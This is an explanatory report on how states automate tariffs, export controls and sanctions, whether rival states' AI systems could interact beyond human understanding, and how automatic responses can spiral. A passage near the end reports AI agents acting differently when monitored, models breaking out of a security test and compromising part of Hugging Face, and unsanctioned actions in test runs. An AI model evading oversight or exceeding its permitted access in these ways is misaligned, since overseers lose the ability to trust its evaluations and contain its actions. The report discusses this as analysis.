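# Automated trade and policy exchanges between rival states' AI systems, and whether people could still understand them

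## What states have automated in trade, finance and rule enforcement

States control trade with one another by taxing imports, limiting exports and banning dealings with particular people or firms. Politicians and officials set these measures, but computer systems increasingly apply them, and some use artificial intelligence (AI). When two rival states both automate this work, the output of one state's system can become the input of the other's. Many automatic steps could then together raise import taxes, stop shipments or move money without any person having chosen that result. Whether people could still follow such an exchange depends first on how much governments have delegated, and to what sort of system.

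### Basic terms

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A learned algorithm gets its behaviour from data. For example, engineers give it records of many past shipments, labelled to show which were fraudulent, and adjust its internal numbers until its predictions match those labels. It can be accurate without anyone having a written rule to read. A language model is a learned algorithm trained on very large amounts of text so that it can answer questions with text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

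An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as giving answers, using authority delegated to it by a person, firm or state. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) reports that nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form. It says a shift is under way from tools that answer questions to systems that plan their own steps, within goals and boundaries set by a person.

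A response rule determines what a system does next based on what another party does. The rule can be written, such as "If they raise their duty on steel by ten points, raise ours by ten," or learned, as when a fraud detector comes to rate a country's goods as riskier after a run of bad shipments.

The policies come in three main forms. A tariff is a tax on imports, usually a percentage of the declared value, and the rate depends on the product and its country of origin. An export control requires a seller to get a licence before certain goods or technologies leave the country. Sanctions forbid or restrict dealings with named people, firms or states.

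### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving a system part of a decision. Suppose a container of electric motors reaches a US port with papers that list Mexico as the country of origin, but the motors may be Chinese.

| Degree | What the system does with the container |
|---|---|
| Advising | It gives the shipment a risk score, and an officer decides whether to open the container. |
| Drafting | It writes the letter demanding proof of origin, and an officer edits and signs it. |
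| Deciding subject to veto | It sets the duty at the Chinese rate, and that stands unless an officer overturns it. |
| Acting alone | It holds the container and bills the importer, and no officer looks at the case first. |

A system's authority does not depend on how sophisticated it is. A tax computer applying a fixed formula can act on its own, while a ministry may use its most capable language model only to edit meeting minutes.

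### Customs

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which collects duties and inspects cargo, uses AI widely. It accounted for 83 of the 238 AI uses that its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, listed for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Those uses include facial recognition, so the count doesn't show how many of the systems involve trade.

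The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a polemical document about exporters who send goods through a third country to avoid a higher tariff, gives the fullest official account of the trade side. It says that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has built machine-learning algorithms and language models into the platforms that pick out suspicious cargo and direct officers towards likely offenders. CBP also uses AI to scan containers and identify risky shipments before they arrive, according to the document. A panel on HSDF The Podcast similarly said that the software flags what looks odd, and officers and specialists then investigate whether it matters. According to Briefly's *Here are Custom and Border Protection's rules for using AI*, a digest of press coverage, a CBP directive also tells staff to verify AI-generated content before they act on it. It is unclear how strictly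 the agency enforces this rule.

Officially, these systems only advise, but in practice the line between advising and deciding is less clear. If officers can open only a fraction of the containers that arrive, those with low scores pass uninspected, and no officer makes a separate decision about them.

The methods behind the White House's figures give an idea of what such software looks for. Exiger, a private supply-chain firm, looks for goods that enter a third country from China and leave for the United States under the same six-digit product code, at a similar value and close together in time. It treats a stay of under 90 days as a sign of goods passing through rather than of real manufacturing. The Commerce Department looked for the same eight-digit product imported from China and exported to the United States from one local region within one quarter. Altana, another supply-chain firm,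 traced links between individual facilities and estimated potentially illegal trade at $303 billion a year, though the White House concedes that this may include goods the middle country really did transform. The lowest of the document's five estimates is $40 billion. Because these methods can disagree about whether a factory in Vietnam or Poland is smuggling goods or making them, choosing a method is a policy decision even when it looks technical.

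The administration wants to join these tools into a single platform, called the "Detective Border", that would compare declared origins with routing histories, company ownership, factory capacity and X-ray images. Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026) described the platform as under development, but Semafor's *Trump administration accuses China of dodging tariffs* (2026) reported that White House adviser Peter Navarro told journalists CBP had launched it. Most likely, several components already run but the combined platform does not. Enforcement has intensified. Shipments in which CBP found discrepancies after release rose from 93,744 in the 526 days before the January 2025 inauguration to 323,677 in the 526 days after it. The White House attributes the rise to the use of existing legal powers, and the figures do not isolate any effect of AI.

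Higher degrees of delegation appear in peripheral customs work. In March 2026, after a US trade court order, CBP described a portal it was building to refund duties collected under an emergency-powers law. According to the accounting firm EY (2026), the portal is designed to take in an importer's claim, remove the emergency duty from the record, recalculate duty and interest, and route the refund, while staff can still review. That is deciding subject to veto, although EY does not describe the portal as AI. A 2025 paper on CBP in the document database of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, includes automated border clearance for "trusted traders" among the agency's AI applications. Clearance without an officer would be acting alone, but the paper does not make clear whether this system is in use or only planned.

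Outsiders also have trouble telling how CBP uses AI in trade enforcement. US senators have asked the agency how it uses, tests and audits the technology, and whether it notifies those affected, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Other trade bodies have delegated much less to AI. The US International Trade Commission, which investigates harm from imports, reported only off-the-shelf commercial products in its *Inventory of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* (2026), including an assistant that transcribes and summarises meetings.

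### Export licences

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, BIS reviews licence applications with other agencies.

People keep an unusual degree of control over export licensing decisions. BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine, and its head, Under Secretary Kessler, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every one, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to figures that the ranking member of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) gave in July. Such delays are one source of pressure on governments to drop human review. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity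 Classification*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that BIS pilot language models for classifying goods, the step that determines which controls apply to a product. Even if BIS did this, the models could advise or draft while officials still made the licence decisions.

Export policy also includes a written rule for responding to other states. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, extends licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Under the rule, the department will also monitor which countries tolerate evasion and "consider" consequences for them, such as import restrictions or a lower standing in the US control system. The word "consider" leaves the decision to officials. If a future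 version replaced it with a numerical threshold and a monitoring system, much the same rule could be applied automatically.

China also has export controls. In October 2026 its commerce ministry announced that it would add 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to a list that requires registration before export, as Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reported. The announcement does not show how far software decides individual cases there.

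### Sanctions, negotiations and central banks

Governments enforce sanctions by publishing lists of names, which banks and shipping firms compare with their customers and payments. Because a name can have several spellings, screening software typically scores near matches, and a score above a set threshold stops the payment until a compliance officer clears it. Private firms usually choose the software and the threshold, so banks under the same law can differ in how much they delegate to software, and a system that misapplies a foreign rule can block lawful trade without any government having asked for it.

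In trade negotiations, an AI system might summarise the other side's proposals, draft a counter-offer or even make one. The UK's Department for Business and Trade, which negotiates the country's trade agreements, has introduced an AI tool called Ask DBT. Ingham's *Whitehall's AI playbook* (2026) reports that it answers staff questions from the department's intranet, and that in a trial it dealt with 61 per cent of queries immediately, which cut the time spent on routine matters such as IT, travel and expenses. The tool advises staff on matters far removed from tariff offers. Governments hope AI will do more in trade. In September 2026, ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, declared that AI could help authorities simplify procedures, remove needless non-tariff barriers and bring trading partners' positions closer together, according to RIA Novosti's *Министры G20 считают, что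 ИИ может помочь снять торговые барьеры* (2026).

Central banks affect one another through exchange rates and reserves, the foreign money and bonds that a state holds. A central bank defending its currency may follow a simple rule, such as selling reserves once the currency falls below a set level, and a trading program could carry out that rule. Selling another state's bonds would move their price, and that state's central bank might react. The two states' systems could interact this way, but that possibility is not evidence that any particular central bank has delegated the decision to a program.

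### Private systems that react to state policy

Private firms' automated systems, like a state's own, can have effects across borders. Trading programs buy and sell on news of a tariff, pricing software passes a duty on to customers, and compliance software classifies goods and prepares customs forms. No ministry instructs these systems, but the other government responds partly to their combined reaction.

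After the US tariffs of 2018, China's direct share of American imports fell while the share of some 40 other countries rose. Part of this shift came from factories relocating and part from relabelling, and the White House does not claim to have separated the two. Customs then adapted its screening to the new routes, and the White House says offenders switch tactics quickly. Software that compares duty rates and shipping routes could shorten each round of this contest, but how far it has done so is conjecture.

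The two routes also overlap. The White House built its case on estimates from two private firms, Exiger and Altana. Another, Tru Identity, is working with CBP on the entry process for goods, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*. In the other direction, the November chip rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, which makes private compliance departments part of the enforcement. International Trade Insights (2026), a law firm's blog, tells importers to expect more frequent requests for documents as the new customs tools arrive. Firms that use AI to answer such requests face legal limits. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 301 Tariffs*, a CBP ruling on the use of AI in customs business has led traders to re-examine their automated data flows.

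### The tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world, which led commentators to ask whether AI had already moved from enforcing trade policy to making it. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published its method. It said that calculating the effect of every foreign tariff and regulation was "complex, if not impossible" (memo quoted in Confino 2025), so it instead calculated the tariff that would bring trade with each country into balance.

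The derivation is short. Let m be US imports from a country and x US exports to it. A tariff increase of Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ, where φ is the share of the tariff that passes through into prices. Imports then change by ε × φ × Δτ × m, where ε, a negative number, measures how strongly buyers respond to prices. Setting the new level of imports equal to exports gives

Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m).

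USTR set the size of ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the formula reduces to the trade deficit divided by imports, as Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025) pointed out. The government then halved the result and set a minimum tariff of 10 per cent. If the US imported $100 billion of goods from a country and exported $40 billion to it, the deficit would be $60 billion, the formula would give 60 per cent and the announced tariff would be 30 per cent.

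The formula has no term for the other country's tariffs, although the resulting tariffs were called "reciprocal". It also holds exports constant, so it leaves out retaliation. Economists at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found that the value used for φ measured how tariffs affect retail prices, when the formula needed their effect on import prices. With the correct measure, Vietnam's rate would have been 12.2 per cent instead of 46, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025).

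Within days several people noticed that chatbots suggested much the same method for setting tariffs. Dawn's *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's* (2025) carried one such report from the technology site The Verge. Rohit Krishnan, writing on the blog Strange Loop Canon, asked the major language models for an easy way to set tariffs that would put the United States on an even footing over its trade deficit, with a minimum of 10 per cent. All of them gave very similar answers. In *Is the US Government handing its tariff decision making to AI?* (2025), Alpert, a former member of the Biden administration, took the match as a sign that officials may have handed their judgment to a chatbot. Alpert also cited tariffs on uninhabited islands as evidence that nobody had checked the list.

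The resemblance is weak evidence that the White House used a chatbot. Krishnan's question already included the goal, the request for a simple method and the 10 per cent floor, and dividing the deficit by imports is close to the only easy way to base a tariff on the deficit. Krishnan suspected that the idea came from a 2011 book by Navarro, in which case the chatbots and the White House could have drawn on the same source. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited government economists. Neither Krishnan nor Alpert produced a chat log, a draft or a witness, and Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* acknowledges that "we can't know".

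There is no proof that any official asked a chatbot the question, or that the answer shaped the rates. Even if both happened, the chatbot would only have been used for advice, and somebody would have ignored part of that advice, since Krishnan found that the models' answers included warnings against the method they supplied.

### Whether two states' AI systems have set policy against each other

People conducted the tariff exchange that followed between the United States and China. USTR's list of documents includes a presidential order of 9 April 2025 adjusting rates to reflect "Trading Partner Retaliation and Alignment", a joint statement from talks in Geneva on 12 May, and an order the same day that changed the rates on China again. Another order, in February 2026, ended some of the tariff actions. When the White House accused China in August 2026 of running a smuggling network through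 third countries, Beijing likewise responded with a public rebuttal (Ang, 2026).

None of the American and British systems described above sets a tariff, licensing policy or sanction in response to another state's AI, so none is a documented case of two states' AI systems setting trade policy against each other without human decisions. This evidence does not rule out such cases elsewhere, especially in governments that publish no inventory of the systems they use.

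## What it means for an exchange to escape human understanding

There is no documented case of two states' AI systems setting policy against each other, but we can still work out what people would lose if it happened. That depends on what counts as understanding. An economist may correctly forecast that steel imports will rise next year without knowing why, and a customs officer may know that software flagged a container without knowing how it calculated the container's score.

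*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) gives a definition precise enough to test. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, wrote the paper, still a draft, for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. It concerns traders and central banks, and it deliberately explores a bad scenario, though Brunnermeier expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh its risks. Saphir, who covered the meeting for Reuters, reported that attendees found the paper useful for framing the problem, but that central bankers were more occupied with nearer-term questions.

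### Understanding relative to a question

Brunnermeier starts from the mental map, or "representation", that a person or machine uses to organise some part of the world. The map contains the possible situations and actions, an account of how actions change situations, and categories that group similar cases to keep the map manageable. Someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if adding more correct detail to the map would not change the answer to that question.

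The formal condition, which Brunnermeier puts in a footnote, is

‖a(M, i) − a(M′, i)‖ ≤ ε, for every correct refinement M′ of M and every i in 𝓘.

M is the representation, and M′ is the same representation with more true detail. The letter a stands for what the person asking wants to know, so a(M, i) is the answer obtained from M after an intervention i, such as a new tariff. 𝓘 is the set of interventions and policy changes under which the answer has to hold. The double bars denote the distance between two answers, and ε is the largest distance the person asking will tolerate.

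Suppose officials in state A want to know how many percentage points state B's system will add to its steel duty if A raises its own. They need an answer for any rise of up to 20 points (𝓘), correct to within one point (ε). Their model is that B adds half of whatever A adds, so they expect a rise of 10 points to bring a response of 5. A colleague then finds that B's system also takes account of recent smuggling cases, which changes the response to 5.4, but the model is still correct to within one point. Another colleague finds that B's system matches any rise above 15 points in full. B would therefore respond to a rise of 20 points with 20 rather than the 10 the officials expected, so they did not understand B's response. They would have understood it if they had asked only about rises of up to 15 points.

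The definition doesn't require a complete model. As Brunnermeier remarks, economists can understand how people behave in aggregate without modelling the 80 billion neurons in each of 8 billion brains. But nobody can prove that they understand something, because another true detail could always overturn their answer. Any claim that people understand an exchange is therefore provisional, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

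Many philosophers hold that understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Brunnermeier's test is weaker, since a crude rule of thumb that worked well enough would pass it. The weaker standard is reasonable for trade policy because a minister mainly needs to know what will follow from a decision.

### Prediction and control

A forecast can succeed merely because conditions stay the same. Suppose ten years of records show that B raises its duties about two months after A does. Software could learn that pattern and forecast well until A announced that it would retaliate automatically, giving B a reason to behave differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique. A relationship measured under one policy may no longer hold when the policy changes, because people adjust. Brunnermeier builds the critique into the definition by making the set of interventions part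 of the question. The same software might correctly forecast what B will do if nothing changes but fail to forecast what B will do if A automates its retaliation.

Control is also separate from understanding. Rajan's *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"* lists the ways people in finance already cope with decisions they cannot explain, including capital requirements, collateral and margins. A bank can hold a borrower's house as security without knowing how the borrower makes decisions. Similarly, a government could cap the duty its system may set without knowing how the system chooses a rate. Conversely, a minister might understand an escalating exchange perfectly but be unable to end it, because the other state would have to stop too.

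Brunnermeier ties control more closely to understanding. If an official must approve an AI agent's action but cannot tell why the agent proposed it, the approval makes someone liable but restores no control. This argument is convincing for case-by-case approval but less so for a cap, which limits the damage whatever the reason for the action.

### Four kinds of opacity

A single AI system can be opaque on its own. Engineers can record every number inside a neural network, the kind of learned algorithm behind most current AI, and still be unable to use the record to explain a complex decision accurately. A language model can write out its reasons, but as Brunnermeier points out, those reasons are another output and may not match the computation that produced the answer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical paper about scientific computing, observes that opaque models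 make it hard to answer what-if questions, which make up most of Brunnermeier's test. Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) cites the researcher Jenna Burrell's point that a system may be understandable in principle but not in practice. An officer who uses a fraud detector, for example, may not understand it even if its engineers do.

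It is also possible for each system to be clear while their joint behaviour is not. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who repeatedly choose among 50 moves. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it by the rule

new score = (1 − α) × old score + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current mix of moves.

Here α is the rate at which the player forgets. The player then picks each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where a larger β means a stronger preference for moves that have done well. Galla and Farmer drew the payoffs at random, but nothing after that was random, and anyone could read both players' rules in full. In some games the players settled on fixed strategies, but in many others their strategies kept changing chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start grew until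 long-range forecasts were useless. Galla and Farmer describe the most complex cases as effectively random.

Researchers could still map where chaos was likely. Play tended to settle when one side's gain was the other's loss and memories were short, and to stay unsettled when the two sides' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In Brunnermeier's terms, a researcher might understand whether two such systems will settle down without understanding what either will do in the ten-thousandth round, because even a tiny correction to the starting point would change that forecast.

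Later work found chaos in both smaller and larger games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can arise with just two players and two moves each. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) showed that in games with many possible moves, the range of conditions under which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

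Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved a more basic limit in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* by showing how to construct a two-player game in which a standard learning process can imitate any computer program. It follows that no general method can decide, for every such game and starting point, whether play will ever reach a given situation. The proof covers learning in continuous time, and they left open whether it extends to players who update in separate steps, as computers do. These results show that people might be unable to foresee the joint result of two governments' response rules even if both governments published them in full, though they don't show that any particular pair of tariff systems would be chaotic or undecidable.

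AI agents with many components raise the same difficulty. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how an error in an agent's perception may go unnoticed, narrow its reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool at the fourth step and cause a failure at the seventh. Explaining each component separately would miss this chain. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call behaviour "emergent" when it arises from interaction and cannot be deduced from the individual components. They regard research on the resulting risks as only beginning.

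*Conversable Complexity* (2026) offers some reason for optimism. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that change state by a fixed rule. Each square is trivial to understand, yet the grid as a whole can form highly complex patterns. An agent built on a language model is harder to understand than a square, but researchers have more ways to study it. They can watch what it does, alter its internal activity or question it in plain language. Replacing capable agents with simple formulas would therefore not necessarily make an exchange between states easier to follow.

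When an exchange is too fast for people to follow, they may still be able to understand it later. Two systems might exchange fifty changes in import duties in a minute and leave a full log for investigators to read the next week. Flash crashes, in which prices fall very fast and then quickly recover, pose this problem in markets. How much investigators can learn from a log depends on the systems that produced it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) cautions that logs make an agent's behaviour more traceable but give no direct access to the internal state behind it. A log could show that State B's system raised its duty four seconds after State A's without showing why.

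In other cases a group of people understands something that no single member does. On the bridge of a large ship, the captain, the navigator and the crew who take bearings each do part of the work, and none could bring the ship into harbour alone. Philosophers disagree about whether the group itself can understand. *Collective Understanding* (Delarivière, 2020) argues that some groups can. This fourth kind of opacity is normal in any large society, and it does no harm as long as a person who needs an answer can find someone reliable to give it.

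### What a society understands

Brunnermeier calls this collective understanding. A group understands something, relative to a question, if its members' partial representations, connected by trustworthy institutions, together pass the test above. The trust is justified when every part has at least one member who understands it and the institutions let people evaluate performance, detect deviations and impose consequences.

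No individual has ever grasped world trade. Shipping agents know routes, customs officers know the rules on origin, and economists estimate how buyers respond to prices. Prices connect much of this knowledge, a point Brunnermeier takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. When steel becomes more expensive, a builder will use less of it without having to know which strike or duty raised the price. On this definition, society can plausibly understand roughly how much a steel duty will cut imports without knowing which town will lose its factory. Its institutions can also find mistakes. Economists at the American Enterprise Institute could identify the error in the US tariff formula of April 2025 because the government had published the formula.

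An exchange between states escapes human understanding, relative to a question, when no person, and no group joined by institutions its members can justifiably trust, has an answer that would still hold as more correct details were added. Brunnermeier does not give this definition, but it follows from the preceding one. The same exchange might escape understanding on what next month's duties will be but remain clear on who is paying them.

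Aspirin is a test case for how little detail understanding requires. By Brunnermeier's account, it went on sale in 1899, and doctors learned its effects from observation and statistics. John Vane explained the mechanism only in 1971, and his explanation did not change how doctors prescribed the drug. So society had understood aspirin, for the purpose of prescribing it, for seven decades without knowing how it worked. This is easier to judge in hindsight, because a doctor in 1950 could not have ruled out that the mechanism, once known, would reveal a danger to some group of patients. If it had, the same definition would imply that the profession had not understood the drug.

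### When one side understands more

In ordinary bargaining, one party often knows something the other does not. The seller of a used car knows that the gearbox is failing, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can ask about it or pay a mechanic to check. Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding is a deeper gap, in which one party can reliably predict how the other will respond in the relevant situations, while the other's best available account of the first is systematically wrong.

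The paper's main example is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought its thirty-seventh move in the second game was a mistake, and the move's value became clear only later. Brunnermeier holds that understanding was asymmetric when the move was played, and that the asymmetry disappeared once experts understood its logic.

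The Go example fits the definition less well than Brunnermeier suggests. The definition concerns how well one party can predict the other's response, but a program can evaluate a board better than its opponent without predicting the opponent's next move. Go also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which helped experts recognise a good move in retrospect, whereas governments often disagree about what counts as winning a trade dispute.

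Two AI traders that cannot understand each other are a different case, which Brunnermeier calls mutual non-understanding. A trader that is an erratic black box to its counterpart may not understand that counterpart either. In exchanges between states, people could lose track of two systems that were reacting badly to each other, even if neither system was clever or had a better model of people than people had of it.

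### The objection that nobody understands the economy now

Rajan objects that the world and the people in it are "plenty complicated even today", and if no one has ever understood the whole economy, it is unclear what there is to lose. People, like AI systems, may pursue aims their employers never set or be unable to explain their own decisions, and Rajan asks whether AI would make a difference in kind. Galla and Farmer's work gives the objection some support. They compared their model with laboratory experiments on how people learn in games and concluded that human decision-making may well operate near or inside the chaotic range.

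In a 2024 talk quoted by The Sociable, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said he thought that perhaps one per cent of people really understand the financial system, and asked what would happen if that fell to zero. The figure is a guess, but a drop from very few people to none would matter more than its size suggests, because people can understand a system collectively as long as at least one person understands each part. While such specialists exist, a minister can consult them.

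Brunnermeier replies that people can safely rely on things they do not understand in depth only if those things have certain properties. A drug is stable, so the result of a trial stays valid. It is not strategic and cannot fabricate evidence about itself. Its effects are bounded, so a limited number of trials can cover them. An AI agent, by contrast, may change with every update, behave differently when tested and gain new ways of acting as it becomes more capable. If a rival state retrained its tariff system yesterday, the system's five years of mild responses would reveal little about how it will respond next month.

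There is some evidence that AI agents act strategically. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models changed their behaviour when given cues that someone was monitoring them, but notes that the researchers had designed the situations to elicit this. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of a security test and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the test's solutions. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. These incidents show that agents can exceed the limits people set for them, but none involved deceiving a trade regulator.

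The reply is weakest where it treats adaptation and strategy as new. Exporters change their routes when customs officers learn the old ones, and governments bluff. Brunnermeier's claim that people share concepts is a better argument. An American official can imagine what a Chinese official wants, but a learned decision rule may not translate into any human category. This will vary by system. Language models learn from human writing, and researchers have found some recognisable concepts inside them. There is less reason to expect such concepts in a program that has learned only by maximising a reward. The reply also doesn't apply to a tax computer with a fixed formula, which is stable and doesn't act strategically, although two such computers might still combine badly. Nobody has yet measured the gap between what AI systems understand and what society understands, which Brunnermeier lists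 as a task for future research.

So the objection defeats any claim that people would go from full understanding to none, but a narrower loss is plausible. Past behaviour would become a poorer guide to future behaviour, and there might no longer be any person who understood some parts of the economy.

### What rivalry adds

Rajan also asks whether the contest is between humans and AI, or between people with AI on both sides. An exchange between rival states would be the second kind. Each government might understand its own system quite well, because it would have the code, the logs and the engineers, but it could not inspect the other state's system. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on the international politics of AI, separates opacity that comes from a system's complexity from opacity that comes from secrecy. Rivalry can add secrecy even to simple systems.

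Suppose state A's system responds to any rise in state B's tariffs with a rise half as large, and B's system does the same to A. Anyone who knew both rules could work out by hand that the increases would shrink toward zero. But officials in each state know only their own rule, and the two states have no institution they both trust to combine the rules. Without one, they lack collective understanding in Brunnermeier's sense, even though someone understands each rule.

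This step is an inference, because Brunnermeier does not apply the definitions to rival governments and discusses states only in connection with dependence on foreign technology and international coordination of financial stress tests. The gap may also be smaller than the example implies. Tariff rates are public, so each side can study the other's past responses, and a government might publish its rule to deter its rival. But past responses cover only situations that have already arisen, and a rival might doubt that the published rule was the one in use. Governments also have a reason to keep their rules secret, since a rival that knows when a system will retaliate knows how far it can safely go.

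A government could use its own AI to model the rival's system. Brunnermeier considers a similar idea for finance, with a panel of AI systems checking the output of others. He warns that near-identical models will make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them is little better evidence than the output of one. Somebody would also have to check the checking systems. If both states modeled each other's systems, they might end up with conflicting accounts of the same exchange.

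### A checklist

Whether people still understand an exchange depends on four questions, and an exchange can pass on some and fail on others. Explaining an exchange afterwards needs its own entry because Brunnermeier is inconsistent about it, writing in one place that AI traders could manipulate a central bank without being detected even afterwards, and in another that central bankers would recognise a trap once they were in it. Attribution is difficult when every step responds to an earlier one, because both sides can truthfully say they were reacting. It therefore helps to ask which change would have prevented the outcome.

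| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Predict | Can people say in advance, within a stated tolerance, how the systems will respond, including to moves that nobody has tried? |
| Explain afterwards | Can investigators establish why each system acted, as well as the order of events? |
| Attribute | Can they identify the rule, setting or decision that made the difference, and who had authority over it? |
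| Intervene | Can someone change the outcome in time, and does that require the other state to act as well? |

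## How automatic responses between states can run away

People can fully understand an exchange between two machines and still fail to notice it in time. In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, and both sellers' prices were rising.

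### Two booksellers on Amazon

The biologist Michael Eisen, whose laboratory wanted a copy, found the cause by checking the page day after day. As Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, explains, profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook began the day at price p, it ended the day at

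p × 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 × p.

The price therefore grew by almost 27 per cent a day and doubled about every three days.

A later retelling, *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025), gives profnath's factor as 0.9963, but the prices support Eisen's figure of 0.9983. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook asking $3,536,675.57. Eight rounds at Eisen's factors raise that to within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93, which bordeebook reached on 18 April, while using 0.9963 would give about $23.3 million. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), published a week after the peak, also gives 99.83 per cent.

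Each rule made sense by itself. A seller with a copy in stock wants to charge slightly less than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it needed a margin. But neither program had a maximum price. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program then lowered its own price to $134.97.

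This exchange would pass most of the tests for human understanding. An outsider with no access to either program could predict the next price to several digits, explain the previous ones and identify the two rules responsible. Either seller could have ended it at any time, but neither checked the prices for more than a week.

Chiodo and Müller call such cases algorithmic collisions, in which systems that work acceptably alone do harm when they interact, often because the people who deployed them did not know what else was running. They compare this to a dinner party where the host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty and the guest thought it rude to leave food on the plate. The guest kept eating until one of the two researchers, who was also at the table, explained each side's custom to the other. They also calculate that if the booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second,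 the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds and the annual output of the United States in under twelve. Their early concept paper argues from examples, so it shows that collisions can happen but not how common they are.

### Two tariffs that respond to each other

The same arithmetic applies to two states whose tariffs depend on each other. Let tA be the tariff that state A charges on B's goods, in per cent, and tB the tariff that B charges on A's. Suppose each state has a simple response rule:

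tA = a + rA × tB

tB = b + rB × tA

Here a is the tariff A would charge if B charged nothing, and rA is the number of points A adds for each point of B's tariff. The letters b and rB do the same for B. The tariffs stop moving when both equations hold at once. Putting the second into the first gives the resting point:

tA = (a + rA × b) / (1 − rA × rB)

tB = (b + rB × a) / (1 − rA × rB)

If A raises its tariff by one point for some outside reason, B adds rB points in response, and A then adds rA × rB points more. The product rA × rB is the loop gain, the factor by which the increase grows or shrinks with each round of responses. The tariffs settle if the gain is below 1, because each round adds less than the one before, but if it is above 1, each round adds more.

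Suppose a = b = 10 and A moves first with a tariff of 10 per cent. If both states respond at a rate of 0.8, the gain is 0.64 and both tariffs approach 50 per cent. At a rate of 1.1, the gain is 1.21 and both tariffs rise without limit in the model.

| Trips round the loop | A's tariff when both respond at 0.8 | A's tariff when both respond at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
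| 2 | 33.6 | 61.1 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 94.9 |
| 5 | 45.7 | 185.3 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 640.0 |

In the second case the formula still gives a resting point, but it is a tariff of −100 per cent, which would mean each state subsidising the other's goods. The tariffs move away from that point.

The model resembles one that the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson used for arms races. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey by Hammond and colleagues, cites his work as evidence that feedback loops can contribute to military conflict as well as financial crashes.

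### Why a state cannot judge stability from its own rule

Suppose A adopts a policy that looks restrained, adding only half a point for each point of B's tariff, so rA = 0.5. If B responds at 1.8, the loop gain is 0.9 and the exchange settles. If B raises its response rate to 2.2, the gain becomes 1.1 and the exchange runs away, though A's rule has not changed. A's officials could not tell whether the exchange would settle by testing only their own software, because the outcome also depends on B's response rate.

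A gain below 1 doesn't guarantee a tolerable result either. With a = b = 10 and B responding at 1.8, the resting point is a tariff of 150 per cent for A and 280 per cent for B. At 1.9, the tariffs are 300 and 580 per cent. When the gain is close to 1, a change to either rule that an engineer might reasonably regard as minor moves the resting point a long way.

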